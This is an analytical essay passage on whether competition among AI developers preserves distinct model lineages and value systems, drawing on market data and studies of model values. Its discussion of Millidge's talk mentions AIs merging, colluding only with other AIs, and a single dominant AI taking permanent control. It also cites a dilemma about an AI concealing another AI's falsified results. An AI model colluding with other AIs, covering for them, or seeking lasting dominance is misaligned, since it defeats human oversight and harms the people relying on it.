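| 1% | +9.9% |
| 50% | +2.5% |
| 67% | 0 |
| 80% | −2.0% |

The variant gains share when it has less than two thirds and loses share when it has more, so its share settles at two thirds. After 92 months it has about 60 percent instead of 99 percent. The effective number of variants eventually falls to 1.8, rather than to 1.

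As a variant spreads, its advantage has to fall by more than its starting value, or the variant still takes over. If s were 0.10 − 0.08p, for example, the variant would still have an advantage of about 2 percent a month when it made up nearly the whole population. Increasing returns instead make a variant's advantage grow as it spreads. If s were −0.05 + 0.10p, a variant with less than half the population would die out and one with more than half would take over.

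### Millidge's plankton

The AI researcher Beren Millidge used this kind of selection to argue for a future with many AIs, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to a fear that he traces to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". The fear is that if AIs can copy themselves quickly and must compete for resources, those that spend any on values other than gaining power will lose, until only identical AIs devoted to power are left.

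Millidge's counterexample is plankton. They compete intensely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, but no "uber-plankton" has replaced the others. He gives several reasons why competition in nature produces variety:

- Returns diminish, so further improvement in one ability eventually gains an organism very little.
- Energy budgets are finite. An organism that spends energy on armour has less for speed, so none can be best at everything.
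- Each species creates niches for others, such as its predators and parasites.
- When a species becomes common, others evolve to counter it. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone who is trying to take over.

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed another explanation, that conditions in the water change before any species has time to drive out the rest. This explanation may be the most relevant to AI, where the leading model changes every few months.

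Some of the reasons on Millidge's list apply less well to AI. A plankton species that adapts to dim light usually does worse in bright light, but a model that learns more law needn't become worse at programming. One reader replied to the talk that a single large model outperforms many smaller specialised ones for the same training cost. A finite budget still forces a developer to trade some skills off against others, but this matters less once a successful developer raises more money.

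AI may also remove a limit on how large a single power can grow. Millidge argues that the ancient Egyptians never built a world empire because a pharaoh had to rely on generals and officials who had their own ambitions. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. He expects AIs to cooperate far better than people do, perhaps by merging into larger minds, and he accepts that this could lead back to a single dominant AI, which he thinks would be permanent.

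The analogy is weakest on values. Plankton differ in shape, diet and defences, but in all of them selection favours leaving descendants. AI developers could likewise differ in price, speed and speciality while training their models to please the same customers. Millidge's own theory suggests that values will converge. He argues that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved because they help animals survive and cooperate, and that AIs of roughly equal power that deal with one another repeatedly might develop something similar. If he is right, competition could preserve many lineages while reducing the number of value systems. Other readers doubted that the shared values would be good, since a strategic AI might cooperate only while it benefited, and only with other AIs.

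### Specialisation

A developer can survive without having the best model overall if its model is better for some customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of AI through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve kinds of use it tracked on OpenRouter. Programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released a cheap coding model in August 2025.

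Customers also differ in how much capability they need, and there is evidently a market for models well below the frontier. On an index where the best available model scored above 0.7, the models customers used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid about $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation.

But separate niches don't guarantee separate lineages, because one developer can fill several. It can distil its large model into a small one and sell the small one to translators. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model mostly took demand from older versions of Sonnet. A niche protects a different lineage only if that lineage's developer has something the leader can't easily copy, such as private data.

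Developers also differ in how they make money. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) identifies three strategies behind the growth of AI assistants: reaching a huge audience, connecting the assistant to a company's other products, and selling a premium service. Anthropic's Claude seems to fit the third. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Claude earned $2.76 per American mobile user in May 2026, compared with $1.74 for ChatGPT, according to BitsMinds. The Smith School's researchers warn that these strategies may not coexist as easily when growth slows and investors become less generous.

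### Customers who want a second supplier

Companies have good reasons not to depend on one AI developer. Its service might fail, its prices might rise, or it might withdraw a model they rely on. The more of a company's work one supplier does, the more a backup is worth, which is an economic form of frequency-dependent selection.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2026), a trade association of technology companies, states that 78 percent of companies use two or more families of models and 59 percent use three or more. The figures come from its summary of *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for it. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, think a single winner is less likely in AI than it was among web browsers, because people use several AI products,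 whereas most people stuck with one browser. They add, however, that each use of AI costs money, which helps companies that can subsidise it from other businesses.

Customers who use a second model may barely rely on it. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's business customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent to about 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those customers did over 90 percent of their work with a single model, and the researchers think they were mainly experimenting with the others.

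If every company gave 90 percent of its work to the same leader and 10 percent to the same backup, the effective number of suppliers would be only 1.2, and the backup might not survive. In the earlier example of a $400 billion market, the backup would earn $40 billion a year and need $25 billion for training, so running costs could take no more than 37.5 cents of each dollar of revenue. The outcome is much better if companies choose different leaders. If half chose one supplier and half chose the other, each supplier would have half the market, even though every company still split its work 90–10.

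A second supplier may also offer the same lineage as the first. By late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter were each available from at least ten hosting companies. A customer that rents the same model from two hosts is protected if one has a power cut or raises its price, but both copies will make the same mistakes.

### Rivals backed by states

Because a government needn't recover the training cost from customers, it can keep a lineage going after the market would have ended it. The Swiss and South Korean projects mentioned earlier are examples, and Abu Dhabi's government has funded the Falcon models of its Technology Innovation Institute.

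OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* explains why a country might pay for this. A country that relies on imported AI is exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls, and foreign developers may give it only selective access to their most capable models. These risks grow as a foreign leader becomes more dominant, so state support could increase as commercial rivals fail.

Borders also divide the market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so an American developer that beat every American rival would not automatically replace Chinese lineages. Suppose two blocs each account for half of the world's AI use and each allows only models built at home. Even with a monopoly in each bloc, the effective number of lineages worldwide would be 2.

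State-backed models can differ in values too. China requires generative AI services available to its public to uphold "core socialist values". This makes Chinese and American models less likely to converge completely, although few people who want diversity as a hedge against mistaken values are looking for censorship. State backing also makes a lineage's survival depend on one government's choices. A government could push its developers to merge into a national champion, or it could seek quick results by adapting a foreign open-weight model, which would not add a lineage.

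So far, public funding has produced few developers near the frontier. The OECD notes that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to CCIA, more than 23 times the Chinese total. That comparison leaves out public money, so it is a poor guide to how long China could support its developers.

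### Changing leaders and falling prices

GPT-4 kept its lead for about a year, but the lead now changes much more often. CCIA counts 13 changes at the top of a popular coding leaderboard in 22 months, or about one every seven weeks. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February.

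In the selection equation, turnover in the lead can prevent exclusion, much as Hutchinson suggested for plankton. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the share of whichever has the better model grows by 10 percent a month relative to the other's. If the lead changes every two months, the leader reaches only 55 percent before it starts to lose ground. But if the same developer leads for three months in every four, its advantage averages 5 percent a month, and it will have 99 percent of the market after about 92 months. Turnover therefore keeps both in the market only if each leads about half the time.

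A count of lead changes does not show how many developers are taking part, since two could produce all 13 by taking turns. OECD figures show that the number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number at what the OECD calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8. A model is on this frontier if no other offers the same quality for less, so the eight include developers of both cheap, fairly weak models and the most capable ones.

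Prices have fallen steeply, though estimates differ. According to the CCIA summary, the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell 98 percent, from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40 at the end of 2025. (The starting date must be wrong, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023.) Demirer and colleagues estimate a thousandfold fall in two years. The OECD's index, which covers many levels of quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

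RBB Economics concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition, and that vigilance is better than broad regulation in advance. CCIA's members would benefit from that advice, but the OECD, which has no such interest, also finds that leadership is highly contested. The OECD is more worried about the future, because it expects the risks from scarce chips, data and skills to grow.

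### How close the leaders are

Turnover is easier when rivals have similar capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model was 5 points below the best closed model on September 1, and that Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, or about four months. Nagle and Yue found that open models usually match a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier, according to an MIT Sloan article. Some of that speed may come from distillation, so a small capability gap doesn't necessarily mean that the lineages are independent.

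Nagle and Yue also calculated that OpenRouter's users could have cut their costs by more than 70 percent, and improved performance on benchmarks by more than 14 percent, by moving to better open models. Many hadn't switched, which suggests that buyers care about things benchmarks miss, such as reliability or trust in the developer, or that they don't compare models very often. Either would give a developer that falls slightly behind some time to recover. Individual subscribers probably give it less time, because their retention is low.

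### Four ways to measure concentration

How concentrated the market looks depends on the measure used. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four measures: revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic. He finds that data that cover the whole market or are comparable are hard to get.

The available figures measure different things. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports spending and tokens at Vercel, which runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz gives token shares for OpenRouter. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) gives download figures from Hugging Face, and Xpert.Digital estimates web traffic.

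| Measure | Where and when | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Vercel, August 2026 | Closed models 86%, open-weight 14% |
| Tokens | Vercel, August 2026 | Closed models 44%, open-weight 56% |
| Tokens | OpenRouter, June 2026 | Closed models 31%, open-weight 69% |
| Downloads | Hugging Face, late 2025, models with over 1 billion parameters | Meta 23%, Alibaba 20%, Mistral 7%, DeepSeek 4% |
| Web traffic | AI websites, after Gemini 3's release in late 2025 | ChatGPT and Gemini together over 86% |

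The market looks most concentrated when measured by web traffic. Gemini had 18.2 percent and ChatGPT about 68 percent, so the effective number of services was at most about 2. For downloads, the four shares in the table imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 0.10, so the effective number of publishers could have been as high as 10.

In the Vercel figures, closed models account for 86 percent of spending but only 44 percent of tokens because they cost more. An average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average token price on the gateway fell by 23 percent, which fits a move towards cheaper models.

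Three customers show why the other measures differ. A hospital that downloads Qwen once and uses it all year on its own computers adds one download but no revenue for Alibaba, gateway tokens or web traffic. A student who visits ChatGPT every day on a free plan adds hundreds of web visits but no revenue. A bank whose agents run on Claude under a direct contract may spend millions of dollars without appearing in the traffic, download or gateway figures.

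Gateways also attract customers who like to shop around. CCIA reports that on one of them, the combined share of the three largest American developers fell from about 72 percent in June 2025 to 29 percent a year later. Demirer and colleagues caution that OpenRouter's users are disproportionately young companies and programmers, so its shares don't represent the whole market. Download figures, by contrast, change too slowly. Meta still led in downloads in late 2025 although it had released few models since April, so the count presumably included many downloads of old models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

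Thomas concludes that where shares can't be measured properly, competition authorities should look directly at the effects of a company's conduct, and researchers should survey customers. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki 2026) proposes tracking several indicators together, including entry, switching, changes in market position and access to inputs such as chips. Both approaches are meant to detect market power. For judging whether lineages will survive, revenue is probably the most useful of the four measures, because it pays for the next training run. Token counts are a better guide to how much work each lineage does, but they don't measure how important that work is, and a few thousand tokens used in a medical decision matter more than a million used in role-play.

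### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the structure of the market is still unsettled and depends on two things: how interchangeable models become, and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Combining them gives four scenarios. He is mainly interested in who would profit, but each also has consequences for lineages:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely lineages |
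|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many, with thin profits |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Few |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Many, mostly specialists |
| Big AI | No | High | Few, with large profits |

"Brent Crude" is the least stable for lineages, because it resembles Bertrand competition, which can leave only one developer. Several oil companies survive because each can produce only so much oil. A shortage of chips could have the same effect in AI while it lasted, because a developer whose chips are all in use gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

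"Generic AI" has room for the largest number of general-purpose lineages, but developers would have little reason to build them. If customers regard all models as equivalent, they won't pay extra for different values, and a company can save money by adapting someone else's base model. "Specialized Frontiers" would also have many lineages, but a model that excels at designing engines offers little protection if the general-purpose models that advise governments share a mistaken value system.

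At the frontier, the present market resembles the "Big AI" scenario, since training is expensive and customers pay a large premium for closed models. A few months behind the frontier, it resembles "Generic AI", since companies can choose among many cheap models. Which part earns most of the money will depend on how much work still requires the newest models.

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, also consider computing power the most significant bottleneck. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, and the three largest cloud providers held 74 percent of their market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Dozens of lineages could therefore depend on the same few suppliers, which could favour some developers or charge so much that the weaker ones close.

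Nvidia is also trying to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie developers to Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other hardware. European merger rules might not normally have covered the deal because Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, even though many lineages rely on it to reach users.

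Gahntz recommends some policies in nearly every scenario, including making it easier to switch cloud providers, requiring AI services to work with one another, and using public purchasing to support alternatives. Public purchasing could be particularly useful for preserving lineages, because a government could require its agencies to use two models with different ancestors for important work. This would pay for a second lineage even if one model were slightly better at everything.

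## How alike the values of separately built models already are

Using two models with different ancestors protects a government against a moral mistake in one of them only if the other doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers have compared the values of different companies' models by giving them the same dilemmas, questionnaires and writing tasks. Some found almost perfect agreement and others found tens of thousands of disagreements, in large part because they chose different questions.

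### Why unrelated models might agree

Two models can have similar values because one learned from the other's outputs, but the similarity could also arise in at least four ways that don't involve copying.

Developers pre-train their models on much the same public text, so the models take in the same moral opinions in similar proportions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, think this probably caused the convergence they measured, though they didn't test it. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, suspect the same cause, because the models they tested had preferences roughly matching those common in rich Western democracies.

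Developers also use similar post-training methods, and most rely on people or other AI models to score answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to rate each answer in a large set, and found that automated judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed. A developer that relies on automated judges may train its model to avoid answers that a minority would have preferred.

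Shared customers may also make the values of different companies' models more alike. A bank choosing an assistant will reject any that lectures its clients on the ethics of debt, so every company that wants the bank's business has a reason to train that habit out.

A country's laws affect every developer that sells there, which can make their models' values more alike. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* that all the flagship models they tested ranked privacy first or second among 16 values. One reason they suggest is that breaching privacy is illegal in many countries. Laws can also make models' values differ, as China's rule on "core socialist values" may do.

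How much a new lineage would add to the diversity of values depends on the main reason existing models' values are alike. If the main reason is pre-training data, a new base model trained on the same web pages would probably have similar values. If it is that developers sell to the same customers, a model from a non-profit or state-funded developer could differ more, because its developer wouldn't need to please those customers.

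### Larger models have more similar preferences

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used the choices to calculate each model's *utility* for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had more similar utilities. Most models also had similar preferences about 150 proposals for American policy. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that models give nearly identical rankings when forced to choose, based on a values dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works.

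Part of the trend could come from larger models answering more consistently. Suppose two models have exactly the same preferences, but random noise accounts for half of the variation in each one's measured utilities. The correlation between the two sets of measurements will be only about 0.5, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. If noise accounts for only a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be about 0.9, although neither model's preferences have changed.

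The team's results make this plausible. Smaller models more often contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while the largest did so less than 1 percent of the time. But random errors can't explain why the largest models are so similar, because they make models look less alike than they are.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in dilemmas where a driverless car must hit one of two groups. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, including the groups' ages, their sizes, and whether they were crossing legally, affected the choices of 75 model configurations, then compared the results with the average from a worldwide survey of people. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from the human average by about 21 percent, and larger models varied less.

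Two models that are both close to the human average can't be very far from each other. Takemoto warns, however, that the data can't show whether larger models are coming to share one set of values or merely becoming more consistent. The people in the survey disagreed with one another, so if every model moved towards their average, the models would represent humanity's typical view but lose most of its variety.

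### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, two AI models wrote possible actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions and gave them to five American and five Chinese models. The correlation between each pair of models was 0.99 or 1.00.

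To calculate these correlations, Huang and colleagues counted how often each model picked each of the ten values, then compared one model's ten totals with another's. They didn't compare individual choices, so two models' totals can match closely even if the models disagree about every hard question.

Suppose models X and Y answer 1,000 questions that involve four values. In 950 of them, one option is plainly the best advice and both models choose it. In the other 50, X always chooses self-direction and Y always chooses security:

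| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, 950 easy questions | 450 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Model X, all 1,000 | 450 | 350 | 150 | 50 |
| Model Y, all 1,000 | 450 | 300 | 200 | 50 |

The correlation between X's totals and Y's is 0.98. If X instead chose self-direction on 25 of the hard questions and security on the other 25, and Y made the opposite choice each time, their totals would be identical and the correlation would be 1.

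Many of the real questions probably have a fairly obvious answer. In one, a mother learns that her former partner will take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions beforehand. She could propose a meeting to clarify the agreement or insist on being consulted about all future plans. Most advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever their values.

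The researchers also gave some of the questions to 47 Americans, and the average of their answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the models'. The test doesn't separate AI models from the average American either. Individual people varied far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but some of that variation is noise because each person answered only about 107 questions. Someone who picked a value 11 times might easily have picked it 8 or 14 times with a different sample of questions. A model that picked it at the same rate across all 15,000 questions would do so about 1,500 times, give or take 40.

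The models agreed less when they described themselves. On a standard 40-item questionnaire about values, most pairs of models had correlations above 0.85, but Google's Gemini averaged 0.70 with the others. Rewording the instructions changed these self-ratings nearly four times as much as it changed the choices, so noise may explain part of the lower agreement.

### Contested cases

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared yes-or-no answers from five models, built by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, to 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, pandemic triage and predictive policing. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance.

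The models disagreed less on the 21 scenarios than the result suggests, because Madur put a scenario in this group if at least one model dissented. Five models form ten pairs. If one model dissents, six pairs agree, and if the models split three to two, four pairs agree. The average was 5.4 agreeing pairs, which implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter and that the models split three to two in only about six of the original 100.

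When Madur switched on the models' reasoning modes, the average number of pairs that agreed on the 21 high-disagreement scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Reasoning may make models agree more, but scenarios picked for high disagreement usually show less of it on a second test anyway. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so the models presumably began to disagree on some cases where they had been unanimous.

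Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreements between models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They used AI models to turn random pairs of values into more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between the two values. In one, an employee about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured each value.

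More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. These patterns are good evidence that developers' models have different priorities. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and made many of them harder by giving the user a strong opinion, so the 70,000 figure does not estimate how often models disagree in ordinary use.

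Models from the same company also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 requests on which the twelve models disagreed and 26,295 on which OpenAI's five disagreed. OpenAI trains all five to follow the same published principles. All five broke those principles in 9.7 percent of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to principles that conflict or are open to interpretation. Diversity that comes from such flaws could disappear when the company rewrites its principles.

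Chiu and colleagues found a clearer difference between developers. They tested more than 20 models on 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face, such as whether to hide another AI's falsified results to protect medical trials that are helping dying patients. They ranked each model's values by how often the model chose actions supporting one value over actions supporting another. Care for others ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

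In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique notices a hidden plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Ranking a model's values can exaggerate small differences, because if many values win about equally often, a few choices could move one several places. But models of different sizes from the same family usually had similar rankings, which suggests that the differences between developers aren't just noise.

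Gemini and DeepSeek come from different countries, so nationality doesn't explain that split. Nationality seems to matter more in politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) analysed the moral judgments in models' descriptions of prominent political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgments varied with the model's region of origin and, for the same model, with the language it used. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values.

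This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models cluster together on American policy. They plotted the models alongside simulated politicians, and models can differ measurably and still be closer to each other than Democrats are to Republicans. It is also compatible with American and Chinese models giving the same advice about a custody dispute, which has little to do with either country's politics.

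### What models claim and what they do

Asking a model directly what it values is a poor way to find out. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more, for every pair of the 16. Both models ranked privacy 14th, although it came first when they had to choose between actions. The correlation between stated and choice-based rankings was weakly negative, at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Huang and colleagues found weak positive correlations of 0.32 for their ten models and 0.41 for people. Two models could therefore describe their values in the same way and still act differently.

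A model's answer also depends on which options it is given. Jotautaitė and colleagues wrote 1,079 dilemmas with up to six possible actions, each representing one moral concern. When models from four developers could choose any of the actions, they most often picked care and fairness and rarely picked loyalty or sanctity. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would take the sanctity option, with no alternatives offered, it agreed comparatively often. The choice among several actions is the better guide to a model's values, because a value system concerns priorities under conflict. Some of the similarity between models in those choices may come from the test itself, though, because 1,068 of the dilemmas had a care option and only 803 had a sanctity option.

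Models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that frontier models agreed with one another on the moral label in 91 percent of comparisons and mostly matched the human majority, but gave different reasons than people did. Madur had models name the ethical theory behind each verdict. Gemini chose utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, about 59 percent of the time, while GPT-5.5 was the most likely to appeal to duties. These are only the models' claims about their reasoning, but if they reflect real differences, models that agree today could disagree about a new kind of case. For example, someone who condemns lying because it does harm may accept a harmless lie that someone who thinks lying breaks a duty would reject.

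Models also remain recognisable from their answers. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), software learned to identify nine models from their questionnaire answers in English, then named the right model from answers in Chinese up to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. This shows that the differences are stable, but they may be small, because a model that always answers 5 where the others answer 6 can be identified from that difference alone.

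Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they record only what a model says it would do. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) came closer to observing conduct. In one test, coding agents received an instruction that contradicted their project's documentation. Some agents always complied without mentioning the conflict, and others never did. The same model could also behave differently when it ran inside different software. In another test, whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on its developer. Newer models from rival companies may therefore be becoming more alike in some of what they do while still differing in how they do it.

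### Similar writing

Researchers have studied whether models write alike more than whether they share values. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted every response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. For the 25 models they describe in detail, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

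But two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using responses from 43 of the same models. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range for different models. Pairs in the original research still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But each original pair in that comparison came from a single model, so this is evidence of models repeating themselves.

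There is also no human baseline. About 80 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team ran a small trial with human writers but discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different developers. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on ordinary open-ended requests.

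Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also found that the embedding distance between developers' models shrank by 10 percent from 2024 to 2026. But the distance grew by 9.6 percent when they matched responses sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgments of whether two responses meant the same thing. Across 25 measures of content and form, the distance between different models' responses increased in 14 of the 21 significant changes, while the distance between responses from the same model decreased in 17 of 22.

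The trend in Qiu and colleagues' results comes from 15 fairly small open-weight models in five families, so it may not hold for the largest commercial ones. The differences that grew most were also in habits, such as how a response opens and whether it ends by offering more help, and growth in these doesn't mean that the models' values are diverging.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured which passages of a web page a model considers worth highlighting, a judgment closer to priorities. On its scale of agreement, 2024 models scored 0.056 with each other and 2026 models scored 0.178, compared with 0.040 for human readers. This is clear evidence of convergence, but picking the important sentence in an article is very different from choosing between values such as honesty and loyalty.

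Creative habits and values may come from different stages of training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on general instructions and a few metaphors, none about time, that taught it the format. The model still favoured comparing time to a river. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich did not change this, and the model adopted the new comparison only after five to seven repetitions. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They measured repetition within each model, but if developers' base models learned the same preferences from the same web text, that could also explain why different companies' models write alike.

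Values seem easier to change. In the experiments with Llama and Qwen described earlier, the training stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers largely set its values. Two companies' models could therefore use similar metaphors because of pre-training and still have different priorities.

Embeddings are also a poor test of moral agreement. "Tell your sister the truth" and "Don't tell your sister the truth" share a topic and nearly all their words but recommend opposite actions. Two models could also give identical advice in very different words.

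### From similarity to a number of value systems

The opening example assumed that two lineages' values were 0.9 similar, and two of the 2026 studies found agreement close to that level. The models' verdicts matched in about 90 percent of comparisons in Madur's data, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reported 91 percent. On the similarity-sensitive measure introduced earlier, five equally popular lineages, each 0.9 similar to the others, count as about 1.1 value systems.

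On Madur's 21 disputed scenarios, similarity was 0.54, and the same five lineages amount to about 1.6 value systems. But Madur's selection of scenarios guarantees a high number of value systems. Even with only one dissenter per scenario, the result would be about 1.5. A fair test would choose dilemmas in advance, perhaps ones that people disagree about, and then check whether the models disagree too. It would also include tasks in which the models act. None of these studies does both, so nobody has a reliable figure for contested cases.

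There is strong evidence that models from different developers give the same answers to most moral questions. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models do have different priorities in some conflicts, consistently enough to matter to someone who relies on one of them. It is much less certain whether values are becoming more alike with each generation, because larger models also answer more consistently and the trends in writing are mixed. The models Madur studied had all come out by April 2026, so even the current level of agreement could be different among the stronger models released since.

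Agreement on easy cases still matters, because people who want several value systems are worried about mistakes that nobody notices. In a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, it would have counted as an easy case in a survey. If today's models share such an error, it probably concerns a question on which they all agree. Their agreement is little reassurance, because models that learned from the same web pages and serve the same customers could easily have acquired the same mistake.

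## Whether a few developers could supply many value systems

A single developer could sell several models with different values, so losing a lineage may not reduce potential variety, although most of the evidence so far rests on the assumption that it does. An old argument about radio suggests that one developer might offer more variety than competing developers would.

### Steiner's radio stations

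In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model in which competing radio stations offer listeners less choice than a monopoly would. Suppose 78 percent of listeners want only pop music, 18 percent want only classical music and 4 percent want only sermons. Three stations each earn money in proportion to their audience.

If the stations have different owners, all three play pop. Each gets a third of the pop audience, or 26 percent of listeners, which is more than the 18 percent it could get by switching to classical music. The other 22 percent of listeners turn their radios off. A single owner of all three stations would gain nothing from a second pop station, and so would offer all three kinds of programme and reach everybody.

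More competitors would eventually solve the problem, but slowly. A fourth station would still choose pop, because a quarter of 78 is 19.5. The fifth would play classical music. If existing stations kept their formats, nobody would broadcast sermons until the 24th station opened.

Brenner (1978), in *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes*, lists eleven assumptions behind the model and doubts several of them. For example, Chicago had 61 stations in the early 1970s, so competition there could serve fairly small audiences. And nobody had shown that most listeners would choose silence over their second-favourite format.

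The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, describe an objection Beebe raised in 1977. If everyone will listen to pop when nothing else is on, a monopolist can reach the whole audience with one pop station and has no reason to run the other two. Competitors still have a reason to differ once there are enough of them. With six stations, a classical station gets 18 percent of listeners, whereas a sixth pop station would get only 16.7 percent.

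AI users are probably more like Beebe's listeners than Steiner's. Someone who wants a blunter assistant will usually accept a polite one rather than go without. But a developer that has already paid for a base model can add a variant much more cheaply than a broadcaster can add a station.

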